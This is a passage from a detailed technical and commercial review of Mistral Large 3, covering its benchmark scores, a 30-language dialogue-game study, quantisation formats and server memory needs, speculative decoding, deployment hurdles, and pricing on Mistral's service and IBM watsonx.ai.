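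By the end of April 2026, the leading open-weight models were far ahead of Mistral Large 3. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first among open-weight models with 54, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52. All three were tested with reasoning on. GPT-5.5, the best closed model, scored 60.

That same week, Design for Online, a site that compares AI models, copied Artificial Analysis's more detailed scores for Large 3: 22.8 overall, 22.7 for coding and 20.3 for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work in several steps. Design for Online's own ranking placed the model 159th of 525. Mistral had promised "best-in-class agentic capabilities" on the model card, but Hakimov and colleagues found that the company had published no scores for any of the agent tests on their list, which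 covers browsing the web, working in a terminal and calling other programs.

Large 3 did no better on a small test of programming knowledge, in which the software company Appwrite asks models questions about its own platform for app developers. Appwrite's *Mistral Large 3 2512* (2026) reports that the model answered 169 of 191 questions correctly in May, or 88 per cent, and finished last of 12. This result is less convincing, because a test on which the last-placed model scores 88 per cent is too easy to separate good models from each other. It does suggest that Large 3 was usable for answering questions about a well-documented product, and the whole run cost 69 cents.

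### Thirty languages

Lample argued at the launch that languages were Large 3's strength, and the company's announcement promised support for more than 40. Hakimov and colleagues, most of them at the University of Potsdam, ran the most thorough test of this, in which nine models played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages.

In one game, Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and a partner has to guess it. In others, the players negotiate how to divide items or find their way through rooms described in text. A model plays both sides, and a program referees. The program can score a game by checking whether the players reached the goal within the rules, so the researchers needed no reference answers in Maltese or Latvian. They only had to translate the instructions and word lists, which they did with two other language models.

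Each model played 400 games per language (380 in Chinese, where the word game Wordle doesn't work). The referee stops a game when a player breaks the rules or gets the required format wrong. A model's final score in a language is the share of games it completes multiplied by its average score in those games. In French, for example, Large 3 completed 73.3 per cent of its games and averaged 62.5 out of 100 in them, so its final score was 45.8 (0.733 × 62.5).

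| Language | Large 3: games completed (per cent) | Large 3: quality | Large 3: score | Gemma 4: score | GPT-5.4: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5 | 68.7 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 91.8 |
| German | 78.4 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 90.7 |
| French | 73.3 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 52.9 | 92.3 |
| Spanish | 74.4 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 52.9 | 85.2 |
| Italian | 62.9 | 59.0 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 93.9 |
| Irish | 47.6 | 40.5 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 84.9 |
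| Maltese | 36.6 | 33.6 | 12.3 | 34.2 | 92.0 |

Large 3 averaged 40.5 across all 30 languages and ranked eighth of nine models, ahead of Apertus, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 averaged 88.8, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from China, averaged 62.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Large 3 in every language, including French.

Large 3 trailed a much smaller model, Gemma 4, in 26 languages. The version of Gemma 4 in the study has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token, a tenth of what Large 3 uses. French was only Large 3's ninth-best language, behind Swedish, Polish and Ukrainian, among others. Chinese came fourth, but the Chinese scores left out Wordle, which every model plays badly, and this raised them by two to six points. Without that advantage, Chinese and French would be roughly level, which is still surprising for a French company that had criticised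 its rivals for concentrating on their native languages.

Large 3 came eighth of nine models in the study the following summer, but it could still have been the best multilingual open model in December 2025, as Mistral said, because most of the models that beat it did not exist then. Its performance varied widely between languages. It kept 84 per cent of its English score in French but only 23 per cent in Maltese, whereas GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English.

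A shortage of training text is a better explanation for Large 3's weak languages than its tokenizer. Across the study's open-weight models, scores followed the amount of text in each language that is available on the public web, and Irish and Maltese have less than 2 billion words each, compared with about 35 trillion for English. Tokenizers do cut rare languages into more pieces, and with almost every model in the study, Maltese averages about 3 tokens per word and English about 1.4. But Nemotron 3 Ultra uses the same tokenizer as Large 3, and it scored 32.7 in Maltese and 51.3 in Greek, against 12.3 and 34.7 for Large 3. Nemotron's lead suggests that a developer can improve scores in these languages despite the shortage of text.

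In the larger languages, Large 3 lost many of its points by breaking rules. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 completed 88.7 per cent of its French games, over 15 points more than Large 3, but its quality score in those games was 60.8, slightly lower than Large 3's. The pattern in English was similar. The Azure catalogue, however, lists "instruction reliability" among Large 3's clear strengths.

The researchers' settings may have made the problem worse. They ran every model at a temperature of 1, while Mistral recommends less than 0.1 for everyday use. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and the better one scores 2 points higher, the model picks the worse one about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about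 twice in a billion times at 0.1. In a game with a strict format, one unlucky token can end the game. Large 3 would probably have completed more games at Mistral's setting, though nobody has measured how many more.

The study has other weak points. The researchers ran each language only once, so small differences mean little, and native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages, not including French, Italian or Maltese. Almost no model could finish certain games in certain languages, apparently because of faults in the referee program. These problems affect comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models, since all nine models played the same games, so Mistral Large 3's rank of eighth in the overall average is unlikely to be an accident.

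### Images and long documents

Mistral's statements about image reading are inconsistent. In the Azure catalogue, Mistral lists "multimodal reasoning" among the model's strengths and promises "steady accuracy" with images, but the model card includes a caveat about specialised vision models. Neither statement includes a number. Hakimov and colleagues found no published score from Mistral on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. Other developers reported scores on that test of 73.8 per cent for Gemma 4, 75.3 for Qwen3.6 and 81.2 for GPT-5.4.

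The model card contains two sample programs that send the model a picture. In one, the user shows it a screenshot of a video game battle and asks which move to make. In the other, the model has to read equations from a worksheet and solve them with a calculator. The examples show how to submit an image, but Mistral doesn't include the model's answers, so readers can't judge from them how well it reads images.

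The large independent tests don't show how well Large 3 reads images. One of the Potsdam games involves recreating a picture, but the picture is a grid of typed characters. Artificial Analysis includes images in a few of its tests, but Raschka (2026) cautions in a guide to its index that it mainly covers English text and doesn't fully assess image reading or other languages. A buyer who needed Large 3 for scanned invoices or technical drawings would have had to test it themselves.

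Mistral's advice to avoid very wide or narrow images probably relates to resizing. If Large 3's encoder has the same 1,540-pixel limit as the related Mistral model's, a till receipt photographed at 1,000 by 5,000 pixels would be reduced to 308 by 1,540. Digits 30 pixels tall would shrink to about 9, smaller than one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. Cutting the photo into five squares would keep the digits at full size but produce about ten times as many patches, which would use more of the context window.

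Long documents are the other area where Mistral claimed a strength but published little evidence. The Azure catalogue mentions "long-context comprehension", although Azure offers the model with only half its full context window. None of the four scores that Hakimov and colleagues list involves long texts. A large context window may let a model accept a 300-page contract, but the model may still overlook a clause in the middle.

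The context window also holds fewer words in some languages than in others. At 1.4 tokens per word, 262,144 tokens hold about 187,000 English words, but at 3 tokens per word they hold only about 87,000 Maltese words. Speakers of small languages would therefore fill the window sooner, and the model already performed worse in their languages.

### Whether the comparison with reasoning models is fair

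Most of the models that beat Large 3 by a wide margin are reasoning models, which it was arguably never meant to compete with. The Azure catalogue describes it as "not designed to chase peak scores on abstract reasoning or math-heavy tasks" and recommends it for dialogue, knowledge questions and applied work.

Reasoning certainly has a large effect. Large 3 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's mathematics index in April 2026. Mistral had reported a score of 85 per cent on AIME 2025 for the largest Ministral reasoning model, which has a forty-eighth of the parameters. The two tests may not use the same questions, but the smaller model is unlikely to know more mathematics. It had much more training in working through problems, and it took longer on each one.

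Mistral charged $1.50 per million output tokens for Large 3, and its service produced about 81 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer cost less than a tenth of a cent and took about six seconds. With the same price and speed, a reasoning model that wrote 10,000 tokens per answer would take two minutes and cost 1.5 cents. At 80,000 tokens, the limit Mistral set when it trained the small reasoning models, an answer would take more than 16 minutes and cost 12 cents. For a customer-service chatbot or a program that sorts thousands of emails, those delays matter more than a few points on a mathematics test.

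Mistral made a version of this argument about its Ministral models in its announcement, where it wrote that the number of tokens a model produces matters as much as its size. The argument fits Large 3 less well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*, the model produced 9.8 million tokens in the index tests, while the median for comparable models (open-weight, non-reasoning and above 150 billion parameters) was 7.5 million.

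The Potsdam games give a rough idea of value for money. A run in all 30 languages cost $62.90 with Large 3, $110.50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $255.40 with GLM-5.2 and $980.30 with GPT-5.4. Dividing the average score by the average cost per language gives about 19 points per dollar for Large 3, 16 for DeepSeek and fewer than 3 for GPT-5.4. This calculation slightly overstates Large 3's value, because a game that ends early after a mistake also costs less. Gemma 4 was better value still, with a higher average score than Large 3 and a cost of $18 for the whole run at list prices, or 84 points per dollar.

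Price can therefore justify Large 3's weaker results against GPT-5.4, but not against Gemma 4. Judging it separately from reasoning models also became harder to justify as reasoning became a setting that users could turn on or off within one model. Mistral's own Small 4 has this setting, so a customer can get quick replies to simple questions and slower ones to hard questions from the same model. Large 3 did not offer that choice. Comparing it with other models that answer directly makes sense for tasks such as sorting emails. In mathematics or difficult programming, however, people will generally wait for the right answer, so reasoning models' higher scores fairly reflect what Large 3 lacked.

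### Where it stood in late 2026

By the autumn, Artificial Analysis gave Large 3 a score of 9. The model's weights had not changed since December, but the company had changed the tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of the index, which gave more weight to agent tasks. It removed one test and replaced three others with harder editions, including a test of terminal work and a customer service test whose setting moved from a telephone company to a bank. Further versions followed. Agent tasks had been Large 3's weakest area in April, so a drop in its score was to be expected.

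FlowHunt gives the score more precisely as 9.3 and assigns it to version 4, a label that covers several revisions. It lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced closed model from Anthropic, at 56.0 on the same scale. It also reports that Large 3 scored 4.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

Artificial Analysis also compared Large 3 with only other large, open-weight, non-reasoning models. The median score was 12, so Large 3 was below the median in this group too. It was faster than most of them, at 81 tokens per second against a median of 64, and its price was typical.

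In November the index moved to version 5.0, with nine tests divided equally between office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka warns against comparing scores across versions, and this applies to Large 3 and its successor too. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26, but that doesn't make it three times as good as a model that scored 9 on an earlier set of tests. By then, Artificial Analysis had marked Large 3 as obsolete and was updating only one of its speed measurements.

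## Running the model on a single server

Anyone can download the weights of Large 3 for free, but few organisations own a machine that can run them. The usual choice is a server with eight of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and the main constraint is memory. The router may send the next token to any expert, so the server has to keep all 675 billion parameters in GPU memory, even though many of them aren't used for the current token.

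### BF16, FP8 and NVFP4

Mistral published the instruct model in three number formats. Each stores a number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, some digits, and an exponent that sets the number's scale.

BF16 stores each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the significant digits. Rounding a weight to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4 per cent. FP8 uses only 8 bits. The variant that developers normally choose for weights has three bits for the significant digits, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 6 per cent. Models still work surprisingly well with these errors because each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, and the errors largely cancel.

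NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has 4 bits per weight, enough for just eight sizes and a sign. Because real weights are mostly much smaller than these sizes, the format divides them into blocks of 16 and stores one shared scale *s* per block, itself an FP8 number:

$$w_i \approx s \cdot c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, \pm 0.5, \pm 1, \pm 1.5, \pm 2, \pm 3, \pm 4, \pm 6\}$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 turns it into 6, the largest value the 4-bit format can hold. A weight of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.010. If the same block also contained a weight of 0.3, the scale would have to be 0.05, and the 0.011 would become 0.22 and round to zero. An outlier can therefore cause smaller weights in its block to round to zero, but a block of 16 limits the effect to 15 other weights. A further scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within the range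 of FP8. Each block takes 16 × 4 bits for the weights and 8 bits for its scale, a total of 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

### What fits on which server

NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory for an A100 or H100, 141 GB for an H200, and 1.4 TB for its DGX B200, a server with eight B200s. The table shows how much memory each server would have left after loading 675 billion weights.

| Format | Size of the weights | Eight A100s or H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | Eight B200s (about 1,400 GB) |
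|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,350 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | About 50 GB left |
| FP8 | 675 GB | 35 GB short | 453 GB left | About 725 GB left |
| NVFP4 | 380 GB | 260 GB left | 748 GB left | About 1,020 GB left |

These calculations explain why Mistral AI's model card pairs FP8 with H200 or B200 servers, and NVFP4 with H100 or A100 servers. BF16 would barely fit on eight B200s, with very little memory left to run the model. Mistral AI states on the model's page in NVIDIA's model catalogue that BF16 requires more than one server.

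Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says the FP8 download is about 675 GB. That is one byte per parameter, so Spheron may have calculated the size instead of measuring it. The actual files are probably slightly larger, since developers usually keep a few sensitive parts of an FP8 model in 16 bits.

The NVFP4 figure is too low because it assumes that every weight shrinks to 4.5 bits. NVIDIA says the recipe for Large 3 compresses only the experts and leaves everything else at its original precision. The 654 billion parameters in the routed experts take about 368 GB. The other 21 billion or so, at one or two bytes each, bring the total to roughly 390 to 410 GB, which still fits comfortably on eight H100s.

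The server uses tensor parallelism, which splits every large matrix across the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds 512 of the 4,096 inner columns of every expert. All the GPUs process each token, then exchange and sum their partial results, so the server needs very fast links between them.

Tensor parallelism splits the weights across the GPUs, but every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache because all the attention heads share MLA's compressed record. A full context window takes about 18 GB of cache. After loading its share of the FP8 weights, an H200 has about 57 GB free, enough for three conversations of maximum length or about a hundred of 8,000 tokens, before allowing for working memory. An 80 GB GPU has only about 30 GB free after loading its share of the NVFP4 weights. This is presumably why Red Hat says in its deployment guide that A100 servers may need a shorter context window, for example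 225,000 tokens.

The model needs fewer GPUs on the newest hardware. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* recommends four B200s, with about 700 GB of memory in total, for the NVFP4 version. For text-only use, it also suggests leaving out the vision encoder to make more room for the cache.

### What compression costs

In *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the model card for the compressed version, Mistral AI promises no loss of quality on tasks under 32,000 tokens and warns of a possible small loss on longer ones. It also reports a drop in performance beyond 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the full context window, and tells users to switch to FP8 for such texts. The FP8 weights don't fit on a server with eight H100s, so that option isn't available there.

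Mistral also reports in the card a minor loss on image tests, which it attributes to calibration. NVFP4 compresses both the weights and the numbers the model computes as it runs, and the size of those computed numbers can't be known in advance. The developers therefore set the scales by running sample inputs through the model. The samples were mainly text, so the scales probably fit images less well.

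Mistral later revised the calibration. According to a note in a newer version of the card, which the reseller Haimaker reproduces under the title *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512 NVFP4*, the company updated the weights on 9 September 2026 with help from NVIDIA. The new weights should perform about as well on long texts as the original model, according to the note, but Mistral gives no scores to support this. The old warning about 64,000 tokens still appears further down the page. Mistral deprecated the model seven weeks after the update.

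Red Hat's copy of the NVFP4 card has a table of test scores before and after compression, including a fall from 43.75 to 33.33 per cent on AIME 2025. The table can't be used as independent evidence about Mistral Large 3 because its column headings name Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters. Red Hat either pasted in the wrong table or mislabelled the right one.

The 4-bit NVFP4 format saves memory on any GPU but speeds up the model only on some. B200s can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and Mistral reports a significant speed-up on them. The older A100s and H100s can't, so vLLM uses a routine called Marlin, which unpacks the weights into a larger format just before each multiplication. Mistral says to expect no speed gain over FP8 on these GPUs. It also recommends FP8 for further training, since NVFP4 can be less precise.

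Some volunteers and small companies compress models much harder. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512 GGUF* offers versions from 1 to 16 bits, in a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. At 2 bits per weight, Large 3 would take about 170 GB, which fits in a large workstation's ordinary memory, though it would run slowly there. The page gives no scores showing how much quality each version loses. The files list the architecture as "deepseek2", so software loads Large 3 as if it were a DeepSeek model.

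### Speculative decoding

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Each run reads billions of weights from memory and does fairly little arithmetic with them, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. Speculative decoding uses that spare capacity to check several tokens in one run. The technique dates from 2023, according to LMSYS's *SpecBundle & SpecForge v0.2* (2025), and it needs a second, much smaller model to draft the tokens that the large one checks.

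Mistral released such a draft model for Large 3, called Eagle after the method behind it. Eagle models work from the large model's internal vectors as well as from the text, which makes their proposals more accurate than a separate small model's would be. With Mistral AI's recommended settings, each round goes as follows:

1. The draft model proposes three tokens, one after another.
2. Large 3 processes all three in a single run, and computes its own probabilities for each of those positions and for the one after them.
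3. The program goes through the proposals from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and Large 3 gives it *p*, the program accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and any after it, and draws a replacement from the tokens to which Large 3 gives more probability than the draft model did.
5. If all three proposals pass, the program takes a fourth token from Large 3's probabilities for the last position.

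Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the draft model proposes "Paris", "," and "which". If Large 3 accepts the first two tokens but replaces the third with "and", the round produces three tokens for one run of the large model. A round always produces at least one token.

A bad draft model wastes time but doesn't lower the quality of the text, because the acceptance rule exactly reproduces Large 3's own probabilities. If Large 3 gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the token reaches the output as an accepted proposal with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), which add up to *p*.

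If each proposal has the same chance *a* of passing, the average number of tokens per round is:

$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3$$

That makes about 1.9 tokens at a 50 per cent acceptance rate and 2.5 at 70 per cent. The actual speedup is smaller, partly because the draft model takes time too. Because Large 3 is a mixture of experts, the four positions it evaluates in one run may also need different experts. If the experts for each position were selected independently and evenly, the run would need about 15 routed experts per layer instead of 4 and would read about two and a half times as many weights. With a single user, that could cancel most of the benefit. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than this, and on a busy server the other users' tokens already require most of the experts.

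Mistral hasn't published figures that establish how much Eagle helps. LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512 Eagle)* describes the speed-ups as noticeable but dependent on the task. They are usually largest for predictable text such as program code. Mistral's suggested command limits the draft model to 16,384 tokens, a sixteenth of Large 3's context window, so Eagle probably doesn't speed up work on long documents.

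### NVIDIA's speed figures

The most prominent speed figures for Large 3 come from NVIDIA and are for the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs that is far bigger than a single server. NVIDIA reported that the cabinet ran Large 3 with up to ten times the performance of H200s, and produced more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt while each user received 40 tokens per second. At 5 million tokens per second, that is 0.2 joules per token and 125,000 simultaneous users per megawatt. The 40 tokens per second is about half the speed that Artificial Analysis measured on Mistral's own service.

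NVIDIA used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It ran the model in NVFP4 and used separate GPUs for reading prompts, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and for writing answers, which mostly requires moving data to and from memory. NVIDIA had not yet added speculative decoding, so the figures may understate the cabinet's later performance. H200s have no native support for NVFP4, so part of the tenfold gain probably comes from the number format rather than the faster chips.

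NVIDIA, one of Mistral's investors, sells both generations of hardware and wants customers to upgrade. In its more promotional announcement, NVIDIA left out the words "up to" and claimed a tenfold gain. The gain varies with how fast each user's answer has to arrive, and tenfold is the best case. Neither post gives the speed of one eight-GPU server, which most organisations would need to know before downloading the weights.

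### Getting it to start

Several partners helped Mistral make the model usable on the first day. Red Hat's engineers worked with the company on the FP8 and NVFP4 versions, using the open-source tool LLM Compressor. An unmodified copy of vLLM could run both versions. NVIDIA wrote fast routines for the attention and expert layers, and added support for Large 3 to two other programs for serving models, SGLang and its own TensorRT-LLM.

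Red Hat also published a packaged version of vLLM with step-by-step instructions. On a suitable server, a user downloads the package, enters a Hugging Face access key and starts the model with one long command. Spheron estimates that downloading the FP8 weights takes one to two hours, which implies a connection of around 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 15 hours. Red Hat labelled its launch-day package a technology preview and told customers not to use it for production work. Its later guide uses version 3.3.0 of the regular product.

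Large 3 did not work with Transformers, Hugging Face's library, at launch. Researchers use Transformers to inspect models and experiment with them, and many tools for further training depend on it. Mistral wrote on the model card that it "sadly didn't have enough time" to add support, and invited volunteers to do it. It is not clear that anyone did. Dell, which lists its XE9680 server with H200s as compatible, still has the note in its copy of the card. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* includes the successor, Mistral Large 4, among the models that the library supports.

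Mistral AI warns on the model card, under "Complex deployment", that the model can be hard to run efficiently "with constrained resources or at scale". The card also asks for vLLM version 1.12.0 or later, apparently a slip for 0.12.0, the number in Unsloth's copy. Red Hat's sample settings for its OpenShift platform request one GPU and 8 GB of memory, which are placeholder values too small to start a model of this size. NVIDIA's ready-made package, listed under Mistral AI's name, was last updated in February 2026, and NVIDIA now marks it as no longer supported.

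### Whether it pays

An eight-GPU server of this class costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Rental prices vary a lot between providers and change quickly, but at an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, eight H200s would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month.

Mistral's own service charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, so a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer cost 0.55 cents. To match that price per request, the rented server would have to handle almost 4,400 such requests an hour, day and night. If each answer is generated at 40 tokens per second, about 30 people would have to be receiving answers at any moment. If everyone works the same 45-hour week, the number rises to more than 110, because the rent also covers the hours when no one is working.

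One server might handle the round-the-clock load of about 1,200 output tokens per second. At a tenth of the throughput per kilowatt that NVIDIA reports for the GB200, a 10-kilowatt H200 server would process about 5,000 tokens per second. That would be enough only if NVIDIA's figure excludes input tokens, because the load also includes almost 10,000 of those per second. Renting four B200s to run the NVFP4 version would cost less than renting eight H200s if each B200 cost less than twice as much as an H200.

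The sum leaves out the engineers who keep the server running and a backup server. For most organisations, then, saving money was a poor reason to run Large 3 themselves. A hospital or ministry that can't send its documents to an outside company has a better reason, and may accept a half-idle server.

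## Mistral Large 3 on IBM watsonx.ai and other cloud services

An organisation that didn't want to run its own server could rent Large 3 from Mistral or from one of several cloud companies. IBM has sold the model from the first day through watsonx.ai, which Tripathy (2025) describes in *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available* as a development studio for businesses. Customers get a catalogue of models from IBM and other companies, a web page for trying out prompts (the Prompt Lab), and an interface for sending requests from their own programs.

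### Three ways to use it

IBM added Large 3 in three stages, under the name mistral-large-2512. *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, the release notes for IBM's hosted platform, gives the dates of the first two stages. *What's new and changed in watsonx.ai*, which covers the software that customers install themselves, gives the date of the third.

| | Shared model ("multitenant") | Dedicated copy ("deploy on demand") | Self-managed software |
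|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 2 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Where the model runs | IBM's data centre in Dallas | IBM's data centre in Dallas, Frankfurt, Sydney or Toronto | The customer's own data centre |
| Who shares the hardware | Many customers | Nobody | Nobody |
| How the customer pays | By the token | By the hour | For the software and its own hardware |
| Listed context window (tokens) | 256,000 | 256,000 | 131,072 |

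IBM processes prompts to the shared model in Texas, on machines that customers share, and limits how many requests each customer can send per second. Customers with a dedicated copy don't compete for capacity and can choose the region, but their documents still pass through IBM's computers. Only the self-managed version keeps documents in the customer's own building.

The shared model was poorly suited to the European customers Mistral courts. In July 2026 it still ran in only one data centre, according to IBM's *Regional availability of services and features*, while the shared version of the older Mistral Medium 3 ran in three. Anyone who wanted IBM to process their data inside the European Union had to pay by the hour for a dedicated copy in Frankfurt, in a data centre that still belonged to an American company.

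On 12 December, IBM also added an option to encrypt requests with the customer's own keys. This option may not have covered the shared Large 3, because IBM announced it for the text generation interface but mentioned only the Prompt Lab and the chat interface in the model's launch notice.

Self-managed customers waited longest because version 2.3.0 of the software, released in mid-December, did not yet include Large 3. Gaffney, in *IBM launches Mistral AI with IBM*, names banks, hospitals and governments with sensitive data as the likely customers. Besides the GPUs, IBM asks for 48 processor cores, 512 GB of RAM and 969 GB of storage to run Large 3, while Mistral's last Large 2 model needed 5 cores and 140 GB of storage. The 969 GB figure suggests that IBM supplies a compressed version, since the 16-bit weights alone would take 1,350 GB.

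The shorter context window in the self-managed version is probably a default setting rather than a fixed limit. IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai*, in the edition for self-managed software, lists 131,072 tokens for Large 3, half of Mistral's figure. IBM's hardware guide refers readers to that list for each model's "default context window length" and notes that the hardware requirements depend on the length the customer sets. An administrator with enough GPU memory could presumably raise it. At 131,072 tokens, Large 3 has a shorter window than the smaller Ministral 14B, listed at 262,144.

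### What it cost

Suppose an insurer uses Mistral's own service to summarise 20,000 letters a month, with 3,000 tokens of input and 400 tokens of output for each:

- input: 20,000 × 3,000 = 60 million tokens, at $0.50 per million = $30;
- output: 20,000 × 400 = 8 million tokens, at $1.50 per million = $12;
- total: $42 a month.

IBM charged $0.636 and $1.908 per million tokens, according to its *watsonx.ai pricing*. At those rates, the same letters would cost $53.42, which is 27 per cent more than Mistral's price. Nearly every token price on IBM's list is 1.06 times a round number, so IBM probably set Large 3 at $0.60 and $1.80 and then added 6 per cent in a general price rise.

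A dedicated copy costs far more. IBM's *Billing details for generative AI assets* lists a rate of $128 an hour for eight H200s, the usual server for the FP8 weights. IBM charges from the moment the model is deployed until the customer deletes it, even if no one sends a request, so a 730-hour month comes to $93,440. If IBM deploys the smaller NVFP4 weights, eight A100s would be enough, at $46.40 an hour or about $33,900 a month. Dedicated copies also require IBM's Standard plan, which starts at $1,110 a month.

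A dedicated copy on H200s seems unlikely to pay for itself at any volume. At IBM's token prices each letter costs about 0.27 cents, so the customer would have to process almost 48,000 letters an hour before $128 an hour was cheaper. That would require writing about 5,300 tokens per second while reading 40,000, which is probably more than one such server can do. The insurer could deploy a copy for four hours, run the month's letters through it and delete it, but that would still cost $512. The reasons to choose a dedicated copy are its location and guaranteed capacity.

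Large 3 was still cheaper than Mistral's closed models on the same platform. The token prices below are from September 2026. The access fees, which are charged on top of the hourly GPU rate, are from the April 2026 edition of IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* for the hosted service.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Access fee for a dedicated copy, per hour |
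|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | $0.636 | $1.908 | None listed |
| Mistral Medium 3 | $3.18 | $9.50 | $34.30 |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | Not sold by the token | Not sold by the token | $34.30 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | $0.106 | $0.318 | None listed |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.371 | $1.484 | None listed |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.159 | $0.636 | None listed |

Large 3, Mistral's largest model, cost a fifth as much per token as its medium one, probably because of licensing. IBM charges the access fee of $34.30 an hour, or about $25,000 a month, on models that Mistral licenses commercially. It needed no commercial licence for Large 3. Customers of the self-managed software must likewise buy a separate licence, "Mistral AI with IBM", to install Large 2 or the newer Medium 3.1, but not Large 3. Large 3 was still more expensive than the open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI in the table,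 both of which are smaller.

### Why pay for a free download

The insurer pays $42 a month, which isn't enough to rent a suitable server, let alone buy one. A cloud company can charge so little because it runs many customers' requests on the same server and bills each customer only for the seconds it uses.

IBM charges 27 per cent more than Mistral, but at this volume the difference is $11 a month, far less than the cost of getting a legal department to approve a new supplier. A company that already has a contract with IBM can add Large 3 to its existing bill, under security terms it has already checked. In November 2025, IBM opened a plan in Dallas for customers who must follow American rules on health records. The platform includes filters for personal data and a gateway that sends requests to models from several companies through one interface, so a customer can replace Large 3 without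 rewriting much code.

For a customer using billions of tokens a month, the extra 27 per cent would be worth negotiating over. Large 3's open weights help because any other host can offer exactly the same model, whereas a closed model is available only from sellers its owner has approved.

### The partnership since 2024

IBM's relationship with Mistral began with an open model, Mixtral 8x7B. IBM put a version optimised by its engineers on watsonx in February 2024, according to an announcement reposted on TeleInfoToday. Mixtral's Apache licence allowed this without an agreement, but IBM needed one to offer Mistral's commercial models. In May 2024, at its annual Think conference, IBM announced a "strategic partnership" to offer those models in its cloud and on customers' premises.

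The first result was Mistral Large. Ruiz (2024) announced it on 18 July in *Mistral Large is available on the IBM watsonx platform!*, calling it the most powerful model in Mistral's family. Mistral replaced it with Large 2 six days later. IBM then added Large 2 to the platform and began selling the add-on licence for running it on premises.

IBM withdrew the first Mistral Large from four data centres on 8 October 2025, before Large 3 came out. It withdrew the model from the last one, in Toronto, on 12 December, the day the dedicated copies of Large 3 became available there. In July 2026, Mistral AI's guide *IBM watsonx.ai* still showed customers how to call the first Mistral Large in Frankfurt, nine months after IBM had withdrawn it there.

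A large company may hope to get an indemnity from IBM, a promise to cover its costs if it is sued over the model, for example for copyright infringement. IBM's published terms do not extend this to Large 3. IBM's *Foundation models in watsonx.ai* offers the indemnity for "IBM-developed models" and names the Slate and Granite families. The documentation for the hosted service also limits it to IBM's own models. Any protection a customer had for the first Mistral Large in 2024 would therefore not have carried over automatically, and a customer who wanted it for Large 3 would have had to get it written into the contract.

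The limit makes sense from IBM's side. IBM justifies the indemnity, which sets no cap on its liability, by describing how it cleans its own training data with lists of blocked websites and filters for objectionable content. It can't inspect Mistral's data in the same way because Mistral has not disclosed what it trained Large 3 on.

### Whether IBM was a "launch partner"

IBM's role as a launch partner was limited to selling access to Mistral Large 3 from the first day. Mistral's announcement named IBM among about ten services offering the model at launch. The list in C# Corner's *Mistral Unveils Mistral 3, a New Generation of Open Models* also includes Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry, Hugging Face, Together AI and OpenRouter, with NVIDIA's packaged version and Amazon SageMaker to follow.

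AWS's *Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 family now available* (2025) describes the models as "available first on Amazon Bedrock", the company's platform for building AI applications. IBM's notice has the same date, and neither company gives a time of day. Amazon may have been a few hours ahead, but its customers can't have had the model to themselves for any useful length of time.

IBM's own notice was a four-sentence entry in its weekly release notes. It describes what the model is for and where to find it, and doesn't mention a partnership. The tone was much more restrained than in 2024, when Ruiz opened his post about Mistral Large with "FOLKS... it is here!" The part of IBM that contributed to the launch was its subsidiary Red Hat, whose engineers helped compress the weights.

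The release notes also show that on 30 January 2026 IBM made dedicated copies of two small Mistral models, Ministral 3B and 8B, available in the same four regions. These models are easy to confuse with Large 3.

### How long the clouds will keep it

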